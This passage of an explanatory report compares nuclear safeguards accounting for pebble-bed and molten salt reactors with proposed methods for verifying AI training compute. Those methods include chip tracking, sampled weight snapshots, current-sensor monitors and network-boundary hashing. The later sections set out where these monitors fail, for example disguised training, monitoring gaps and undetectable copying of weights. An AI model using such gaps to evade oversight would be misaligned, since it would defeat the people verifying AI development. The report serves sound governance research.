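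The task's first known report covers SMART100, a South Korean design. World Nuclear News' *South Korea to submit safeguards report for SMR design* describes it as a pressurised-water reactor that produces up to 110 megawatts of electricity and refuels every three years. By then ten states were taking part in the task. The report is a useful test of the process, but SMART100 is a light-water reactor, the type the IAEA already knows best. No report on a pebble-bed or liquid-fuel design appears to have been announced. The reports are internal, so one may exist, but it would only be preparation for a safeguards approach.

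### The 10 percent line in the United States

US accounting rules, in Part 74 of the NRC's regulations, address theft and sort nuclear material by how useful it would be to a thief. At least 10 kg of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to less than 10 percent is Category III, or low strategic significance. The same amount in uranium enriched to between 10 and 20 percent is Category II, or moderate strategic significance. Category I covers the most sensitive material, such as larger quantities of separated plutonium.

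Today's US power reactors are in Category III. Kovacic and colleagues noted in 2023 that no licensed US light-water reactor was in Category II. A large light-water core can contain more than 2,000 kg of uranium-235 and still be in Category III because its enrichment is below 10 percent. The Xe-100 will use uranium enriched above 10 percent, so about 9,200 fresh pebbles, or 4 percent of a full core, would be enough for Category II.

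A reactor's category does not depend on whether anyone can count its fuel. South Africa's PBMR, at 9.6 percent enrichment, would have fallen just inside Category III, although its pebbles were as hard to track as the Xe-100's. A molten salt reactor fuelled with uranium enriched to 5 percent would be in the same category as a light-water plant. The NRC has traditionally categorised reactors by their fresh fuel, not by the plutonium they produce. If it continued to do so, the MSDR's category would not change as its salt accumulated more than 1,200 kg of plutonium.

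Most of the rules for these categories have so far not applied to reactors. The table compares a reactor licensed under Part 50, the traditional route, with a fuel plant that handles Category II material.

| | Reactor under Part 50 | Category II fuel plant |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting plan | Written procedures, but no plan to submit | Plan submitted to the NRC |
| What NRC inspectors check against | The regulations | The commitments in the plan |
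| Physical inventory | At least every 12 months | At least every 9 months |
| Loss the system must detect | No set amount | 200 g of plutonium or uranium-233, or 300 g of uranium-235 |
| Limit on measurement error | None | A percentage of the "active inventory" |
| Confirmed loss or theft | Report within one hour | Report within one hour |

The lighter treatment makes sense for light-water fuel. Kovacic and colleagues explain that the assemblies are so large, heavy and radioactive that the NRC expects the protection against sabotage to prevent theft as well. That reasoning doesn't extend to a fresh pebble, which is small enough to fit in a pocket.

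Whether an applicant must submit an accounting plan also depends on the type of licence. Part 50 exempts reactor applicants from submitting one. Part 52, which combines the construction permit and operating licence, has no built-in exemption, so applicants have to request it. In both cases the operator must still run an accounting programme.

### Why neither set of rules fits

Light-water operators can base their programmes on the NRC's Regulatory Guide 5.29 and an industry standard, ANSI N15.8. The standard suggests dividing the plant into areas where records can show, at any time, how many items are present and how much nuclear material they contain. Kovacic and colleagues doubt that the NRC would accept a pebble-bed programme based only on these documents, because the operator cannot rely on counting items alone and the fuel will probably be in Category II. Parts of the NRC's guidance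 for Category II fuel plants might apply instead, but the NRC wrote it for powders and solutions.

Oak Ridge examined the problem for the NRC in *Model MC&A Plan for Pebble Bed Reactors* (Kovacic, Gibbs and Scott, 2020). It found that the Category II rules would be too loose in some respects and hard to interpret in others.

One difficulty is the definition of an item. The rules require a Category II plant to track its items but exempt those containing less than 300 g of uranium-235, which includes every individual pebble. Whether pebbles had to be tracked would therefore depend on how the operator packed them. The operator would have to track a container of 277 fresh Xe-100 pebbles but not one of 276.

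Another is the limit on measurement error, which the NRC sets as a percentage of the active inventory. This is meant to reflect how much material a plant processes:

Active inventory = beginning inventory + additions + removals + ending inventory

Active inventory is the sum of the starting inventory, the ending inventory, additions and removals. The operator leaves out anything common to these terms, such as a sealed drum that stays in storage throughout the period. At a reactor, it is unclear what to leave out. Suppose a plant has the PBMR's core of 452,000 pebbles, and in nine months it adds about 137,000 pebbles and removes the same number. If every term counts in full, the active inventory is about 1.18 million pebbles. If the operator leaves out pebbles that were in the core at both the start and the end, the active inventory is about 550,000, and the permitted error is less than half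 as large. During the first year, when the plant adds and removes few pebbles, the second method gives an active inventory close to zero and allows almost no error.

Kovacic, Gibbs and Scott warn that the reporting limits for Category II plants would be too loose for pebbles, because they would tolerate a discrepancy of hundreds or thousands. A reactor operator who could not find a thousand pebbles would have a serious safety problem, even if the accounting rules allowed that discrepancy.

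They recommend counting sealed drums and canisters as items, and suggest two options for the reactor itself. The operator could either monitor operating data and investigate any reading outside its normal range, or rely on barriers and surveillance and calculate the inventory from the pebbles added and removed. The second option is simpler and closer to current practice at light-water plants. Hogue and colleagues later reached a similar compromise for molten salt reactors.

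Reporting losses will also take more work. The duty applies to any loss by a licensed operator, with no minimum amount, so it covers a single pebble. But an unexpected count only indicates a possible loss. According to Kovacic and colleagues, the operator should first check the records, find the source of the discrepancy and decide whether anything is missing. The one-hour reporting deadline runs from that decision. Investigating is harder at a pebble-bed plant than at a light-water plant, where someone can look in the rack. The missing pebble may be in the core, in a pipe or in the broken-fuel container, or the counter may have made an error, so the operator needs to agree with the NRC beforehand on when an investigation can end.

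### What the NRC has changed

The NRC had cancelled its planned revision of Part 74 by July 2019, along with draft guidance that depended on it. Its recent rule changes have mostly concerned licensing and security. Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026) reports that the agency finished Part 53, a new licensing route for advanced reactors, in March 2026, more than a year before the legal deadline. Part 53 is open to any reactor technology. The Oak Ridge analysis of exemptions predates the final rule and covers only Parts 50 and 52.

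Several other changes respond to an executive order of May 2025 that told the NRC to overhaul its regulations.

| Rule | Status | Parts of the regulations affected |
|---|---|---|
| Microreactor licensing | Proposal planned for March 2026 | New Part 57 and many others, including 74 |
| Materials licensing | Proposed June 2026 | 30, 37, 40, 51, 70, 72, 140 |
| Security | Proposed June 2026 | Mainly 26, 72, 73, 95 |
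| Reactor licensing overhaul | Proposed 2026 | 50 and 52, with matching changes to 53 |
| Use of earlier federal reactor approvals | Final October 2026 | 50 and 53 |

In the US Health Physics Society's table of planned rules (HPS, 2026), only the microreactor rule includes Part 74 among its listed parts. According to Power Magazine, the materials rule would amend Part 70, which contains one of the exemptions that spare reactors from submitting an accounting plan. But the main changes described in Nuclear News' *NRC to make sweeping changes to fuel cycle regs* (2026) concern construction, reprocessing, fuel storage and pilot fuel plants, not reactor accounting. The final rule of October 2026 lets companies use safety evidence from reactors that the Departments of Energy or War have already authorised. The NRC presents it as a way to demonstrate safety functions, so it does not resolve the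 accounting question.

No rule finalised by late 2026 appears to create a category for pebbles or liquid fuel, and no applicant for a pebble-bed or molten salt reactor appears to have published its accounting plan. Part 50 applicants do not have to submit one, and a detailed plan could help a thief, so the first agreed plan may never become public. Kovacic and colleagues advise designers to agree on the plan's format with the NRC before they apply. That is sensible for each company, but if the discussions stay private, the next applicant will learn little from them.

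### What Europe requires

Under the Euratom treaty, the European Commission has its own inspectors, who work alongside the IAEA's. *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974* (2025) replaced rules dating from 2005. It divides enriched uranium at 20 percent enrichment, as the IAEA does, and has no boundary at 10 percent.

The regulation defines an item as "an identifiable unit such as a fuel assembly or a fuel pin". An unmarked pebble fits that definition poorly because nobody can distinguish it from other pebbles. The definition of a batch is more helpful. It covers a portion of material, either bulk material or a number of items, that the operator handles as a unit for accounting and describes with a single set of specifications or measurements. A drum of fresh pebbles or a container of fresh salt easily qualifies. A bin of spent pebbles with different histories could also qualify if the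 operator can justify one set of figures for all of them.

Operators must add up the weights of the items in a batch before rounding, which prevents the rounding errors that Kovacic and colleagues warned about in US records.

The regulation also allows a physical inventory to include "derived estimates" of material that cannot be weighed. These estimates can draw on the relationship between the power a reactor has generated and the plutonium it has produced. The operator of a salt loop could therefore declare a calculated amount of plutonium. Oak Ridge considered this as one option for US reports, and the risk of large errors is the same here.

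All power and research reactors share one design questionnaire. A molten salt plant that separated uranium-233 on site might have to complete the one for reprocessing plants too. For any new reactor, the operator must send a preliminary declaration to the Commission and the national government as soon as it has defined the main design options. Under the IAEA's rules, a declaration is not due until there is a decision to build or authorise the plant. After a declaration, the Commission's inspectors have six months to send initial comments or questions, and the operator normally has 30 days to answer.

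The Commission then writes specific safeguards provisions for the plant after consulting the operator and the government, and aims to adopt them before operation begins. The hardest decisions are therefore made plant by plant, as they are at the IAEA, but under European law the discussion starts while the designer can still move a pipe or add a counter.

The regulation also covers civilian plants in France, with special procedures for those that may serve defence needs. If a French company fuelled microreactors for export, Commission inspectors could examine its factory's accounts even if the IAEA had not selected the factory under France's voluntary-offer agreement. The buyer would have an independent record of what went into the core, though the IAEA would still have to decide how much to rely on that record.

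## Does verifying AI computing pose the same problem?

Several researchers have proposed agreements, often modeled on IAEA safeguards, under which inspectors would check how states and companies use AI computing. The chips are discrete objects with serial numbers, so inspectors could count them much as they count fuel assemblies. But most of the proposed rules concern the calculations the chips perform. Calculations are interchangeable, and a developer can divide them among many chips and several sites, so verifying them is more like accounting for plutonium dissolved in salt.

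### Why limit training runs?

To train an AI model, developers use chips to process huge amounts of text or other data and repeatedly adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. The finished model consists mainly of those weights. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips for weeks or months, and developers measure the size of the run by the number of arithmetic operations the chips perform.

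Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed monitoring only the largest training runs, because the number of operations had proved a useful guide to a model's abilities and the specialised hardware these runs need leaves a large physical footprint. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, mention risks that might justify an agreement, including AI that makes it easier to develop weapons of mass destruction and the loss of human control over AI systems. They think rival states might accept limits only if each could check that the others complied.

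Many of the proposals set a compute threshold, which *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) defines as the amount of computing above which a violation becomes possible. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) describes two laws that already use one. The EU's AI Act requires safety evaluations for general-purpose models whose training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 requires transparency and incident reports from developers who use more than 10²⁶. Neither law caps the size of a training run, but in 2025 Scher and colleagues proposed an international ban on training above 10²⁴ operations.

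The two laws apply to companies, which a regulator can order to keep records and can punish if those records are false. An international agreement would also have to work against a government that controls the data centre and its staff. Most of the methods below are meant for that harder case. The main exception is the work on chip location, which began as a way to catch smugglers.

### Counting the chips

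New chips are fairly easy to track because few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory those processors need, and only ASML, a Dutch company, builds the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a registered data centre.

Chips already in use are harder to account for. The research group Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. But inspectors need to know where the chips are, and the data centres Epoch AI had located held only about 15 percent of the total, or roughly 3 million chips.

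*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore urges governments to start tracking existing chips now and, if politics allows, to gather them at fewer sites. It also advises against putting AI data centres in sensitive military facilities, where verification would be much harder. The US Army's planned microreactors raise the same problem for the IAEA.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes checks that the United States could introduce within about a year. Inspectors would visit a data centre and compare the serial numbers of a random sample of chips with the export records. A label proves little by itself, so inspectors should also confirm that the equipment works. A stronger check is to have a running chip identify itself with its built-in cryptographic key. This is roughly like checking a spent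 fuel assembly by its Cerenkov glow, but it is more specific because each key belongs to one chip.

They also suggest that the government could name a chip at random and give its owner 24 to 48 hours to send it to a nearby US embassy or consulate. An inspector could not ask a reactor operator to send in a fuel assembly this way. Chip operators already remove chips that fail, and staff at one US supercomputing centre replaced about 0.45 percent of 1,056 chips a year.

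Between inspections, a chip's response time can show roughly where it is. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a 10-millisecond round trip means the chip is at most about 1,000 km away. Researchers have built a rudimentary version for Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that a server network would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The network could not track chips in transit or in a warehouse, because chips have to be installed and connected before they can reply.

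Nvidia has since deployed a related system. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company now requires "neoclouds" outside the United States, newer firms that rent out AI chips, to use its Fleet Intelligence software to prove where their chips are. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, the system uses communication delays and other server data, and covers more than 100,000 chips. That is about 0.5 percent of Epoch AI's total.

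The US Congress is considering bills that would make such checks compulsory. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises an MIT Technology Review report on one of them, the Chip Security Act. In March 2026 the chip industry's association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored it, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. Nvidia's new requirement makes it harder to argue that they are infeasible.

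*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that response-time checks backed by physical inspections are the best available approach. It predicts that they will produce leads and raise smugglers' costs, but says that their "significant shortcomings" have received too little attention.

### How many operations did the chips perform?

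Even a perfect chip count gives only an upper limit on the computing. The number of operations is

operations = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that it achieves. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and runs them for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. At full utilisation they would perform 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

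No chip runs at full utilisation for long, and inspectors cannot easily tell how much of its capacity was used. Baker and colleagues report utilisation from below 1 percent to about 90 percent, depending on the type of work, the hardware and the software. Around 50 percent is common in training. Measuring a chip's electricity use is not enough to determine its utilisation, because the energy per operation also varies. Some programs repeat calculations to avoid storing the results, so even a correct count of a chip's operations can overstate the useful work.

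The table shows how many operations inspectors would miss over the 90 days if they estimated utilisation at 45 percent when the true figure was 50 percent.

| Chips | Maximum operations | Operations missed | Compared with 10²⁵ (EU) | Compared with 10²⁶ (California) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 7.8 × 10²⁵ | 3.9 × 10²⁴ | 39% | 3.9% |
| 100,000 | 7.8 × 10²⁶ | 3.9 × 10²⁵ | 390% | 39% |

At the larger data centre, a five-point error amounts to nearly four times the EU threshold. Over a full year it would grow to 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations, which also exceeds the California threshold.

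Large plutonium inventories and large chip clusters pose much the same problem, because the amount inspectors must detect stays fixed while the total grows. By the 3.3-sigma rule, inspectors looking for 8 kg in the 1,200 kg of plutonium in the MSDR, the simulated molten salt reactor, could tolerate a standard deviation of only 0.2 percent. Inspectors looking for 10²⁵ undeclared operations could tolerate a standard deviation of about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is 3.9 percentage points of utilisation for 10,000 chips but only 0.39 points for 100,000.

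Measuring more chips helps only if the errors in the estimates are independent. If each of the 100,000 estimates had its own random error of five points, the error in the average would be less than 0.02 points. But inspectors would probably apply the same model of chip efficiency to every chip, and a mistake in the model would shift all the estimates in the same direction. A miscalibrated instrument biases a plutonium balance in the same way.

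The two problems differ more in what inspectors are looking for. The IAEA's 8 kg figure can be criticized, but it applies in every state and refers to a physical object, a bomb. The AI thresholds above differ by a factor of 100, and a training run does not become dangerous at a particular number of operations. Koopmanschap and Barten also think the computing needed for dangerous abilities may fall over time, so an agreement might have to lower its threshold repeatedly.

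*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that arms control relies on physical measurements that experts can validate independently, and that no comparable method can detect an AI system's harmful effects in advance. This is a fair criticism of any threshold used as a proxy for danger, but it does not apply to chip counts or electric currents, which independent experts can check as readily as the weight of a fuel drum.

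### Shavit's sampled inspections

Under Shavit's scheme, which does not depend on an estimate of utilisation, governments would first register AI chips as they left the factory. The chips' firmware, their built-in control software, would then save a snapshot of the weights in memory at random moments, about once every ten days, and record a hash of each snapshot. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing the file changes the code.

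The operator would keep a transcript of each training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the weights. Inspectors would pick chips at random, read the hashes of weight snapshots stored on them and ask the operator to show which run had produced each snapshot. They could then check whether those runs complied with the rules. They would also examine the chips for signs of tampering.

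The number of chips to inspect depends on how many took part in the run. Take a run of 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the EU threshold, by an operator with 100,000 chips as fast as an H100. It would occupy 314 chips for a year. A chip that logs on average 0.1 snapshots a day has a 95 percent chance of logging at least one in 30 days:

1 − e^(−0.1 × 30) = 0.95

The chance that a randomly chosen chip holds evidence of the run is therefore 0.95 × 314 / 100,000, or 0.298 percent. For a 90 percent chance of finding at least one such chip, the number of inspections in a year is

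n = ln(0.1) / ln(1 − 0.00298) ≈ 771

The IAEA's sampling formula gives almost the same number. Shavit repeated the calculation for runs of different sizes.

| Operations in the run | H100 chips needed for a year | Inspections a year, 100,000 chips | Inspections a year, 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10²³ | 10 | 24,300 | 2,430,000 |
| 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 82 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 314 | 771 | 77,200 |
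| 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 4,030 | 60 | 6,020 |

At a storage pool with 1,000 fuel assemblies, the same 90 percent assurance took 684 measurements, because a state needed to replace only two assemblies. A large training run leaves evidence on hundreds or thousands of chips, so inspectors can check a far smaller share of them. That share must be much larger if the threshold is lower. Sampling also guarantees detection only once a run reaches twice the threshold, because a snapshot taken before the run crosses the threshold does not prove a violation.

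This was a proposed design with several unsolved problems. Many chips already sold lacked the security features it needed. AI training was also hard to distinguish from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so Shavit proposed initially exempting some chips from logging.

### Running the work again

An inspector can confirm that a transcript of an AI calculation is genuine by repeating part of the calculation. The second run is the same process as the first, so it should give the same result. Inspectors cannot repeat a reactor's operation, so at a molten salt reactor they can only compare the measured plutonium with a computer model's estimate.

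In practice the results may differ slightly from one run to the next. Computers round most of the numbers they handle, so the sum of a long list depends on the order in which the chip adds them, and that order can change. Many programs also use random numbers. Baker and colleagues list six such obstacles for inference, the use of a finished model to answer requests, and suggest a remedy for each. The operator can record the starting values for the random numbers, keep requests in the same batches and use whole-number arithmetic, which avoids most rounding. Hardware errors are rare enough that inspectors can deal with them by occasionally repeating a calculation.

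Training is harder to repeat exactly, though Baker and colleagues note that Google DeepMind trained Gemini 1 on fully deterministic computing equipment. A greater obstacle is that repeating a whole training run would take as much computing as the original, so inspectors would repeat only randomly chosen parts. They would do so on a separate computer that both sides had secured, because the operator would not want to reveal its weights or data.

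Random checks are very efficient for this purpose. If a fraction p of the records is false, k checks will find at least one false record with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, calculate that 3,200 checks would detect false reporting in 0.1 percent of records with 96 percent confidence, however many records there are. If every record represented the same amount of work, 0.1 percent of the larger data centre's maximum over 90 days would be 7.8 × 10²³ operations, less than any of the thresholds above. An estimate of utilisation could not be nearly that precise.

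But a repeated calculation shows only that the operator did the work it declared. It cannot reveal work for which there is no record.

### A balance of chip-hours

To look for undeclared computing, inspectors need something like a material balance. The MUF equation works because uranium and plutonium atoms do not disappear unless a nuclear reaction or decay changes them, so inspectors can compare the amount that should be there with the amount they find. Computing operations are not conserved in this way. A chip's idle hours cannot be stored for later use, and its completed calculations leave no stock of operations to measure.

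Time on the chips is easier to account for. Over 90 days, 10,000 chips provide exactly 21.6 million chip-hours. In one version of what Baker and colleagues call compute accounting, inspectors check the operator's declared work by repeating parts of it, then calculate how many chip-hours it should have taken:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × assumed utilisation)

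Suppose an honest operator achieved 45 percent utilisation and declared 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations, while inspectors assumed 50 percent. The declared work would account for 19.4 million chip-hours, leaving 2.2 million unexplained. At 50 percent utilisation, those hours would have been enough for another 3.9 × 10²⁴ operations, so the same five-point error could lead inspectors to falsely accuse the operator of undeclared computing.

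Baker and colleagues accept this risk because a low assumed utilisation would let operators hide work. They suggest that inspectors assume the best utilisation achievable in practice and help operators reach it. Alternatively, inspectors could check that each chip's physical signals, such as its electric current, match those of the declared work. They would then need to know only what kind of work a chip was doing and for how long, not how efficiently it ran.

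In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested this idea on a single Nvidia H200 chip. He clamped a sensor to its power cable and recorded 23.4 hours of current during training, inference and idling. He then fitted a statistical model only to data from the permitted work, inference and idling, so that it would flag anything else.

The model flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second periods that contained training, including training the operator had tried to disguise. In a continuous test, it detected all 188 episodes of training within declared inference, typically after three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. Two earlier studies instead fitted their models to examples of training. Those models were 97 to 98 percent accurate in ordinary tests, but their detection rate fell as low as 43 percent for some disguised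 training that was not among those examples.

These are impressive results for one chip running a small model. One false alarm in 8.8 hours would mean about 11,000 an hour across 100,000 chips, though a rate based on a single alarm is very uncertain. Inspectors would need a second test to tell real alarms from false ones.

The method also needs an accurate reference recording of the permitted work. When Kimpson left idling out of the reference, the monitor raised an alarm for 99.97 percent of the time the chip was idle, which an inspector would easily notice. Other faults in the reference made the monitor miss training without raising any alarm. Testing the monitor on known training can expose some of these faults, but not all. An inspector who has not verified the reference is in much the same position as one who receives a sealed microreactor that nobody from the IAEA saw being loaded.

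### What crosses the boundary

Cankaya and colleagues propose monitoring the data centre's external connections instead of its individual chips. A device on every cable between the chips and the outside would record a hash of all the data passing through, and the operator would store the original data. Inspectors could later choose hashes at random, and the operator would have to send the matching data to a secure facility that checked it without showing it to the inspectors.

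Both sides would have to trust the equipment, a common difficulty in arms control. The design uses passive optical splitters, glass components that divide a beam of light in two, so that the operator can see everything the inspectors receive but cannot alter it. Cankaya and colleagues, who had not yet built the device, estimate that a demonstration version would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, plus modest materials.

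The proposal closely resembles the control boundary that Oak Ridge suggested for molten salt reactors. Both leave the contents unmeasured, control every known opening and depend on walls that somebody has to inspect. The AI version is more accurate, because a flow meter on a fuel line has a measurement error, while a hash either matches the data or does not, and will still match years later.

The disadvantage of verifying AI computing is that a trained model is so easy to move. Plutonium in fuel salt can leave only with a much larger mass of radioactive material, but a model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, less than many phones can hold. An inventory may reveal that plutonium has been taken, but an inventory of a data centre would not reveal that a model had been copied, because the original would still be there. Shavit warns that people could copy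 the weights of an illegally trained model undetectably and run it on consumer hardware, and recovering one copy would not remove the others.

Such a boundary also does not stop undeclared work inside the data centre. It is meant to keep results from leaving, so it would do little against an operator willing to use the model on site. Cankaya and colleagues say that additional monitors on the connections between chips could provide a second line of defence.

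### When the record has a gap

If monitoring fails for a month at a spent fuel pool, inspectors can recount the fuel, but a recount at a data centre would show only that the chips were still there, not what they had done. At full utilisation, 10,000 chips would reach the EU threshold in 11.6 days. With 100,000 chips it would take 28 hours, or 56 hours at half utilisation. Inspectors would have to learn of a failure at a data centre of that size within a day or so, far sooner than the IAEA's traditional three-month goal for irradiated plutonium.

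Computation also leaves no material residue. Baker, who also led the 2025 work, notes in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) that centrifuges used to enrich uranium release distinctive particles that inspectors can detect from some distance. He found no obvious equivalent for AI.

Inspectors might still have an electricity record, which they could use much like the power record of a sealed reactor. If the meter showed that the data centre had used almost no power during the gap, little computing could have happened there. A high reading would be harder to interpret. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that electricity use alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as molecular simulation or financial modelling. The measurements of electric current in Kimpson's test carried much more information because the sensor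 took about 200,000 readings a second, but those readings exist only if the sensor was working.

Shavit's snapshots would help here because the chips would make them without any outside monitor. If each chip logged one snapshot every ten days on average, nearly every chip would have at least one from a month-long gap. Inspectors could use these to learn what the chips had been doing, as long as nobody had tampered with the logging. Idaho's simulation suggests that reactor salt may keep similar evidence.

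AI inspectors have one advantage over nuclear inspectors. If they lose confidence in a data centre, Koopmanschap and Barten suggest that its power could be cut from a single point and inspectors could then verify that it stayed off. Chips cannot compute without power, whereas a reactor still holds all its plutonium after a shutdown. Cutting the power would not stop anyone from running a model already copied out of the data centre, and it would be an expensive response to a minor fault such as a broken camera.

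### Adding up the sites

A state could accumulate plutonium by taking a little from each of its reactors. An AI agreement faces a similar problem because developers can now spread a training run over several sites. Rahman therefore recommends requiring registration for computing clusters above set limits on speed or memory, backed by chip tracking, financial investigation and whistleblowers.

The total for all declared sites combines the errors in each site's estimate. For ten data centres, each with 10,000 chips and a five-percentage-point error in utilisation, the combined error is 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations if the errors are independent, but 3.9 × 10²⁵ if they all come from the same faulty model. Errors from a shared burnup code add up in the same way across ten reactors.

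Shavit's sampling avoids this because it looks for evidence of a particular run. An international inspectorate would treat all the world's chips as one stock and sample from it. He estimated that with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, finding a run of about 10²⁵ operations would take roughly 232,000 inspections a year. At 1,000 chips per inspector, that would require 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. The stock has since grown to 20.2 million chips, which would require about 470 inspectors if they were all that fast.

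None of this would reveal an undeclared data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten think an agreement would first fail at detecting such sites as its threshold was lowered, because smaller facilities are harder to distinguish from ordinary buildings. Of the eight proposed agreements they compared, seven included a register of chip locations and seven included on-site inspectors, but only three included repeating declared work. They found that the proposals gave less attention to finding hidden chips than to monitoring known ones.

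The IAEA made a similar mistake by concentrating its early system on declared facilities, while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in buildings next to ones that inspectors visited. Baker reports that states greatly strengthened the system after they discovered this in 1991, and that the strongest version has had no known major failure. He concludes that AI verification could be manageable too, but only after substantial preparation. Engineers would have to develop ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets, and governments would need to set up a limited system they could expand later. By his rough calculation, inspecting large AI data centres would cost no more than states already accept for nuclear safeguards.

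In 2025, Baker and colleagues described six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features inside the chips, and two use devices outside them (network taps and physical sensors). The others are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. These three need little new technology and could help find undeclared sites, but nobody knows how well they would work against a government with loyal employees. Much of the equipment for the technical layers did not exist or had not been seriously tested.

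Baker's advice to start small follows the IAEA's history. The agency's first safeguards covered only research reactors. It extended them to all declared facilities over the following decade and to undeclared ones in the 1990s. Nvidia's checks on 100,000 chips could be a comparable start for AI, but a company runs them under one country's export rules, and they show only where the chips are.
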